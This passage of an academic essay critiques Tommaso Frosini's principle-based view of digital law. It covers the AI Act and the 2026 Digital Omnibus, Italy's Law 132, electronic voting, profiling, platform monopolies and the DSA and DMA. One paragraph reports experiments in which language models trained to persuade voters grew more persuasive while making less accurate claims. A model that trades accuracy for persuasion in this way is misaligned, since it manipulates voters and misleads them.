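Frosini is not alone in finding EU digital law both too detailed and too vague. Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, have no doubt that AI needs some regulation, but they call the AI Act long, tortuous and full of ambiguities. They compare it to an Italian enabling law, in which Parliament sets the outline and the government writes the rules. Frosini made a similar point in 2023, when he said that some of the EU's detailed digital rules were so hard to apply that the EU left the work to the member states, as if the rules were directives instead of regulations. Each state must turn a directive into national law, while a regulation applies directly.

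Both complaints can be true, because a long law can still be imprecise. Every new provision adds terms that somebody has to interpret. In 2026, for instance, the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. One recital explains the ban in more than 700 words and specifies that cartoonish bodies don't count. But whether a company has broken the law may still depend on how somebody interprets "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

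Frosini's remedy is the harder problem, because principles are usually vaguer than rules and give more discretion to whoever applies them. If he worries about how the police will use facial recognition, he should want a longer and more exact list of conditions. The legislators moved in that direction in the final Act. They replaced the 32 categories of crime with a list of 16, raised the threshold to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and required the police to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the technology.

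Frosini could make his position consistent by asking for exact rules where the state uses force against individuals, and broad principles where companies develop products. Most of his examples fit that distinction, and many liberals would defend it. But he presents principles as the better method for the whole subject.

### From the proposal to the 2024 Act

The negotiations provided the best evidence for Frosini's claim that detailed rules age quickly. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission published the proposal. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models.

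That chapter contains the kind of detail that Frosini distrusts. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and therefore puts extra duties on its developer. Very few models were above that threshold when the negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

The threshold tells developers whether the extra duties apply, which a general principle would not have done. A principle would have stayed current for longer, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The episode is a better argument for making numbers easy to update than for leaving them out.

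The law also became much longer. The EU adopted Regulation 2024/1689 in June 2024 with 180 recitals, 113 articles, 13 annexes and 68 definitions, up from 44. The number of banned practices rose from four to eight. The new bans include predicting purely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime, collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet for recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or in schools. The ban on social scoring now covers companies as well as public authorities, although Patroni Griffi notes that it does not extend to ordinary credit checks. The maximum fine rose to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

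Some changes were in line with Frosini's views. The legislators exempted AI developed solely for scientific research, which had been one of his main concerns. They also required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, and protected companies from fines under the Act if they follow the supervising authority's guidance there in good faith.

### The Digital Omnibus

By late 2025 the Commission had concluded that the timetable was unrealistic, and it proposed a set of amendments that November. The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start. The main dates now look like this:

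| Rules | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| At least one sandbox in each member state | August 2026 | Postponed to August 2027 |
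| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

In the recitals, the European Union acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected". This is close to what Frosini predicted, but the official explanation supports him less. The Act sets out many duties for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and relies on European standards bodies to specify what those terms require. According to the European Parliament, those bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many national authorities were also late.

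Companies therefore lacked detail where they needed it most. A law containing only principles would have left them in much the same position until regulators or courts had decided enough cases.

The Omnibus also lightened some duties. It extended several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones and moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the separate law on machines. Employers must now take steps to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it sufficiently. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may now set up an EU-wide sandbox. These are modest measures to promote AI, of the kind Frosini had asked for.

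The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine bans, including the new one. The EU justified the addition partly by the duty to keep the list under review, so the Act has proved less "still" than Frosini feared. Leoni would have been less pleased, because a company that had prepared for August 2026 learned only at the last moment that it could have waited.

More critics now share Frosini's dissent from the EU's approach. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of the EU's digital rules, and the Commission presented the Omnibus as a simplification. Some critics thought it did not go nearly far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still thinks that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time.

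Other critics think the Act protects people too weakly. Pelino (2024), in *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, doubts that it is as human-centred as its supporters claim and argues that in some respects it is a step backwards. The postponement strengthens this criticism. Software that assesses applications for public benefits counts as high-risk, so the Act's duties on data quality and human oversight are aimed at programs like the one in the Dutch childcare affair, but they now start only in December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply.

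A company can also avoid most of the high-risk duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, documents the assessment and registers the system. In light of the Dutch affair, the delay and the exemptions look like more serious defects than the number of articles.

### Italy's Law 132

In September 2025 the Italian Parliament passed Law 132/2025, which is much closer to what Frosini recommends. It has only 28 articles. It begins with general principles such as transparency, proportionality and respect for human autonomy, and commits the state to promoting AI in research and industry. It allows up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI and related technologies, and provides for sandboxes. It places no duties on companies beyond those in the AI Act. In the courts, it reserves every decision about the law, the facts and the evidence to a human judge.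 It does, however, make it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause someone unjust harm by spreading deepfakes of them without consent.

Italy's AI rules show that a legislature can write the kind of AI law Frosini wants, at least when a longer law already covers most of the risks. Italy could keep its rules short because the EU had already dealt with banned practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

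The law is also short because it leaves many details to the government, which must set them by decree. These include the use of data to train AI and the powers of the supervisory authorities. Ministers therefore gain some of the discretion that worried Frosini in the EU proposal. An Italian enabling law is a good test of his preference for short statutes, because a short statute can move the detail elsewhere.

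The Italian law has not saved lawyers much work either. While it was still a bill, the Commission alleged in a formal opinion that it conflicted with the AI Act in several places. The legal scholar Burelli, also writing before the bill passed, examined these alleged conflicts and outlined some other possible ones. An Italian company now has to follow the AI Act, the Italian law and any decrees the government adds.

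## Democracy, platform companies and who should make the rules

Frosini can distrust regulation because he expects the internet to strengthen democracy even if it is lightly regulated. He set out his reasons in 2020 and repeated them almost unchanged in 2023. He therefore based his optimism on the web and social media, before generative AI reached the public.

### "New mass democracy"

Frosini thinks that people can govern themselves only if they know what is going on, and that information moving freely online makes citizens better informed and draws them into politics between elections. Politicians, in his view, lose the protection of a closed elite and have to face voters in the "telematic square". He calls this the horizontalisation of politics, meaning that citizens help to make decisions instead of receiving them from above.

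The phrase "new mass democracy" comes from a book that Vittorio Frosini published in 1997. The mass regimes of the early twentieth century had reduced individuals to passive followers, but Vittorio Frosini thought computer networks would give each person more freedom and more power to act, as well as membership in a wider community. He said societies were moving in this direction but did not claim they would necessarily get there. Tommaso Frosini quotes this caution but mostly writes as if the change were well under way.

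Frosini observes that optimists and pessimists alike assume representative democracy needs replacing or at least updating, but he doesn't say which he wants or what would happen to parliaments. Italy's Five Star Movement offers a partial example. Its members chose candidates and settled major decisions on an online platform called Rousseau. In February 2021 about 74,000 of them voted on whether to join Mario Draghi's government, and nearly 60% said yes. But the platform they voted on was controlled by a private association they had not elected. When the party fell out with the association that spring, the association kept the membership data, and the party recovered them only after the data protection authority intervened.

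Frosini sees the fear of a "dictatorship of the web" as a repeat of earlier warnings that television would undermine democracy, which he thinks were largely unfounded. This is harder to argue in Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi owned the main private channels when he entered politics in 1994. The economists Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that received those channels early in the 1980s with similar towns that got them later. Berlusconi's party did almost one percentage point better in the early towns in 1994, and the effect lasted for five elections. An effect of that size is far from dictatorship, so Frosini is right that people exaggerated. But the channels showed mostly entertainment in the early 1980s, which suggests that a medium can change politics even when nobody uses it for propaganda.

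### Voting by computer

Frosini is most enthusiastic about electronic voting. He expects it to deliver results very quickly, spare officials long counts, and eliminate the errors and fraud of paper ballots. Referendums would be easiest, since voters only choose yes or no. Parties could also hold primaries online instead of at street stalls. People might eventually vote from home, on a computer or even with a television remote control. He thinks this could reduce abstention and costs, though he accepts that it would need legal and technical safeguards to keep the vote free.

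The results so far are mixed. Lombardy tried the easy case in October 2017, an advisory referendum held on tablets, but technical problems delayed the full result until the next day. Electronic voting has gone better in Estonia, where people have been able to vote over the internet since 2005 and cast just over half of the votes that way in the 2023 parliamentary election. But turnout was about 63.5%, the same as in 2011, when only a quarter of the votes were online. The convenience of online voting seems to have attracted people who already voted, but not many new voters.

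Fraud is a harder problem, since a faulty or malicious program can change thousands of votes without any sign a polling clerk could notice. In March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines that about two million Germans had used in 2005. It held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, which they could not do with these machines because the votes were stored only electronically. The court relied on the principle that elections are public, which the German constitution implies but does not state. This reasoning is very close to Frosini's own method, but here it led to a limit on the technology. The ruling still allows machines whose results voters can check, so it is an argument against Frosini's confidence more than against electronic voting itself.

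### Cambridge Analytica and the secret vote

The most dramatic danger Frosini sees concerns the vote. He mentions the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to sort voters into types. In 2020 he concluded from such profiling that the vote "is no longer secret". In 2023 he wrote only that it might no longer be secret, but added that it might no longer be free or personal either.

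He says that Facebook handed the data over, which simplifies what happened. A researcher's quiz app collected data from the people who installed it and from their Facebook friends, up to 87 million users, and the researcher passed data on to Cambridge Analytica against Facebook's rules. Facebook was at fault for letting apps collect so much. In 2020 the British data protection authority, which had seized Cambridge Analytica's files, reported that the consultancy's methods were mostly standard and that some of its own staff doubted their accuracy.

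For the power of profiling, Frosini relies on the research about 68 Facebook likes and sexual orientation. He says that the same likes identify skin colour with 95% accuracy and political orientation with 85%. The percentages come from a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who analysed the likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. He reports the numbers correctly, but they mean less than he suggests:

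- The 85% describes a comparison between two people. Given one self-declared Democrat and one self-declared Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. It did not identify how 85% of users vote, and it left out everyone who supported neither party.
- The 88% for sexual orientation applies to men. For women the figure was 75%.
- The volunteers had 170 likes each on average. The claim that 68 are enough became famous through a Swiss magazine article about Cambridge Analytica in December 2016.

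Even a much better model would not end the secrecy of the vote, since a party that guesses a woman's politics from her likes still cannot see her ballot. Secrecy stops anyone from verifying how a person voted, so nobody can reliably buy a vote or punish one. Voting from home, which Frosini is willing to consider, threatens secrecy much more directly, because a husband or an employer can stand behind the voter and watch. Estonia deals with this by letting people vote again and counting only the last vote. Profiling threatens the freedom of the vote more than its secrecy, if it helps campaigns manipulate people, and Frosini's 2023 wording at least suggests this concern.

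### Monopoly and the market in ideas

The second danger is market concentration. Frosini says Google has 88% of search advertising, Facebook and its other apps have 77% of mobile social media traffic, and Amazon has 74% of the e-book market, and he calls all three monopolies. Jonathan Taplin gave the same figures in the *New York Times* in April 2017, so they were about six years old when Frosini used them in 2023. The general picture had not changed much, but he would have needed newer figures to show that.

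Frosini thinks ordinary competition law captures only part of the problem. A company this powerful could shape the market in ideas as well as goods, and steer both towards a political system that suits its business. He quotes Louis Brandeis, who warned before joining the US Supreme Court that large centres of private power endanger a free people. Frosini comes closest to his critics on this point. His remedy is more competition, so that new companies can enter the market without the giants crushing them and people get a wider range of information and opinion.

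He also relies on competition to counter falsehood. False stories have always existed, he says, and he compares them to the slander in Rossini's *The Barber of Seville*, which begins as a breeze and gathers force as it spreads. In 2023 he added that organised disinformation is different and worse. He says it attacks the freedom of information itself and spreads faster online because only the user is there to check it. He nevertheless prefers the American rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely frees platforms from liability for what their users post. He answers the worry about disinformation by citing Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in *Abrams v. United States* (1919) that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance in the market.

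Holmes was dissenting from a decision that upheld long prison sentences for people who had distributed political leaflets. He wanted to keep the government out of the market in ideas, and the case did not raise the question of what to do when a private company owns that market. Pollicino (2025), in *Regolazione e innovazione tecnologica nell'“ordinamento della rete”*, uses the same metaphor to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that no private companies have ever dominated a market in ideas as the platforms do, and that running something like a public sphere is central to the platforms' business. He also notes that the US Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treated a platform's choice of which posts to remove as the platform's own constitutionally protected speech.

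Generative AI poses a further problem for Holmes's test. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 different language models. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect earlier research found for television-style campaign advertisements.

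People in these studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which many voters would not bother to do. Frosini can also take some comfort from the first study, in which tailoring arguments to personal details made little difference. That weakens the case for treating likes as the key to controlling elections. But his reliance on Holmes is harder to defend if the same methods make an argument more convincing and less true, because its success in the market is then weak evidence of its truth. More competition would help if people heard several chatbots argue for different sides, but companies would still be competing partly on how well their products persuade.

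### The internet as a legal order

Instead of detailed legislation, Frosini proposes treating the internet as a legal order of its own, an idea he first set out in 2014. He takes it from the American lawyers David Johnson and David Post, who argued in *Law and Borders* (1996) that cyberspace is a distinct place and that the law should recognise a border around it. National law depends on territory, and it is often hard to say where something online happens. Johnson and Post expected the people who ran online services to develop rules, and users to switch services if they disliked the rules.

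Frosini compares the result to the *lex mercatoria*, the law by which medieval merchants are supposed to have governed their own trade, and calls it a *lex informatica*. Users would regulate themselves, each according to their own needs, which he calls self-regulation. The state would support them with "few and essential" laws and step in when they asked for help or needed it. He calls the combination of user and state regulation co-regulation. He bases this division on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot manage. He admits this may look too optimistic.

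Frosini adapted the title of his 2023 article from *L'ordine giuridico del mercato* ("The legal order of the market") by the jurist Natalino Irti. As Frosini summarises the book, Irti held that a market consists of legal rules and that politics must have the final say over them. Frosini departs from much of this thesis, saying that a structured body of rules is the least suitable method for the digital world. In *L'ordine giuridico dell'algoritmo*, Sterpa, de Vivo and Capasso (2023) independently made the same comparison but disagree with Frosini about what creates the order. They argue that the algorithm creates it, both online and offline, and that the resulting environment of rules conflicts with legitimate political power. On that account, users of a social network mostly follow a path laid out by someone else, rather than making the rules themselves as merchants at a fair would.

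The comparison with merchants has other weaknesses. Historians such as Emily Kadens doubt that medieval Europe ever had a uniform merchant law, and think that merchants depended heavily on local courts and statutes. Even on the traditional account, merchants dealt with one another repeatedly and on fairly equal terms, whereas a platform's owner writes the terms of service, enforces them and can change them at will. Frosini names Lawrence Lessig as one of the most convinced theorists of co-regulation, but Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) is best known for the argument that software regulates behaviour. Lessig warned that if governments left cyberspace alone, it would become a very effective instrument of control.

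Facebook once ran something like a test of self-regulation. In 2009 it promised that users could vote on changes to its rules, and that the result would bind the company if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it proposed to abolish these votes. About 670,000 people voted on the proposal, and 88% of them wanted to keep the system. But Facebook had roughly a billion users, so turnout fell far short of the 300 million or so needed to bind the company, and it abolished the votes.

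Self-regulation can work under other conditions. Volunteers write and enforce most of Wikipedia's rules, with little interference from the nonprofit foundation that hosts it. But Wikipedia has no shareholders who earn more when readers stay longer. Marsocci (2011) accepted that those active online should have a role in making rules, but agreed with the view that self-regulation cannot be the only source of rules or operate independently of the law. Pollicino more bluntly calls self-regulation a chimera. In his account, the pioneers of the web promised a space without power, and private companies then acquired the power that states were supposed to have lost.

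The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 has its own version of co-regulation. Very large platforms must assess the risks they create, such as the spread of disinformation, and can agree on codes of conduct with the authorities. Pollicino explains that the codes are voluntary, but that if a platform refuses to take part without explanation, the Commission may count this against it when deciding whether it has broken the law. The EU had tried a purely voluntary code on disinformation in 2018, which he describes as a failure. A stronger code followed in 2022, and the EU brought it under the DSA in 2025.

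This is very different from what Frosini has in mind, because companies and regulators negotiate mostly without users. But the DSA also gives users rights they had rarely obtained for themselves. A platform that removes a post must give the user its reasons and a way to complain, and the user can take the dispute to an independent body. The largest platforms must also offer a version of their feeds that does not rely on profiling. Frosini wants individuals to manage their own affairs online, and they would need some of these rights to do so.

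### More competition without the Digital Markets Act?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a harder test of his position, because it has the purpose he recommends. The EU adopted it in 2022 to make digital markets fairer and easier to enter. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that control services that other businesses depend on. The Commission had named seven by May 2024. Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own products above competitors' products, and they must let users move their data elsewhere. WhatsApp must make its messaging work with smaller services on request.

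Frosini mentions the DMA in a footnote, together with the DSA, as an example of long EU regulations, but he does not examine any of its duties. Some of his usual objections hardly apply to it. It has 54 articles, about half as many as the AI Act, and it cannot burden small firms as he says the GDPR does, because its duties apply only to the largest platform companies.

He could reply that existing competition law is enough and the authorities should enforce it more vigorously. He complains that they have made themselves heard only feebly. But one of his own examples shows why the EU wanted something else. In 2021 an EU court confirmed that Google had unlawfully favoured its own shopping service in search results, and Frosini cites the judgment for its description of Google as "superdominant". The Commission had opened that investigation in 2010, and Google's last appeal failed in September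 2024, too late for a competitor that needed help in 2010. As Pollicino points out, the DMA sets rules in advance, whereas competition law traditionally applies only after the harm.

A liberal who dislikes permanent supervision could instead support breaking the companies up. Betzu (2021), in *Poteri pubblici e poteri privati nel mondo digitale*, calls the DSA, then still a proposal, a timid response and puts forward a "Brandeisian" plan to split the digital oligopolies. The plan would be a drastic use of state power, but the smaller companies might then need less supervision. It fits Frosini's quotation from Brandeis better than Frosini's own remedy does. Tafani (2025), in *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale*, reports that Brandeis said in 1913 that a country could regulate competition to keep it alive, or give up on competition and regulate private monopolies. He thought this was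 a choice between forms of government and more than a matter of economics.

By that standard the DMA is mixed, because it opens some markets to newcomers but also allows gatekeepers to remain under supervision. Frosini could criticise it for leaving them in place without contradicting himself. But he cannot reasonably ask for new competitors, reject advance rules because they are detailed, and leave the rest to spontaneous order, since that order produced the monopolies he complains about.

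Some of the rules would also make his own theory more plausible. Johnson and Post's argument depends on users being able to leave. Someone who leaves a dominant messaging service loses touch with everyone who stays, unless the law requires the service to carry messages to and from its rivals. So the self-regulation he wants requires a competition rule like this, at least on platforms people use mainly because other people are there.

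### Frosini and digital constitutionalism

Frosini shares more with the supporters of digital constitutionalism than his attacks on EU law suggest. Iacovino (2022), in *Il costituzionalismo digitale*, asks, as Frosini does, whether to reinterpret the old freedoms or write new provisions. Pollicino, like Frosini, starts from the classic purpose of constitutionalism, which is to limit power. Pollicino also shares one of Frosini's complaints, saying that the GDPR and the AI Act often work like "directives in disguise".

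They disagree about what follows from private power. Pollicino thinks constitutional law must govern "horizontal" relations between private parties as well as the traditional "vertical" ones between the state and the individual. German courts have let constitutional rights influence disputes between private parties since the 1950s, and the EU's Court of Justice did something similar when it held Google responsible for personal data. American courts mostly refuse to do this because they think constitutional rights bind only the state. Even in Europe, Pollicino prefers legislation, because judges had been filling a gap that elected lawmakers had left. He uses "digital constitutionalism" to mean the EU laws that followed, which regulate digital technology to protect constitutional values, beginning with dignity.

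Betzu also wants law to limit the platforms, though he has doubts about the label and asks in one section heading whether we need a "digital constitutionalism" at all. Betzu (2021), in *I poteri privati nella società digitale*, would rather strengthen the constitutional side of competition law. Betzu (2020), in *Libertà di espressione e poteri privati nel cyberspazio*, says that politics should guide technological change and keep it within constitutional principles. Frosini would accept the principles but not the political guidance, because he sees in it the same statism that he sees behind the AI Act.

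Frosini calls his approach technological constitutionalism. He mentions "digital constitutionalism" mainly in his footnotes, where he credits the term to Betzu. The distinction is useful because Frosini's project is mostly about the freedoms that technology gives individuals, while digital constitutionalism is mostly about the companies that own the technology. He also discusses these companies and quotes Brandeis against them, but he identifies no institution that could make them give anything up.
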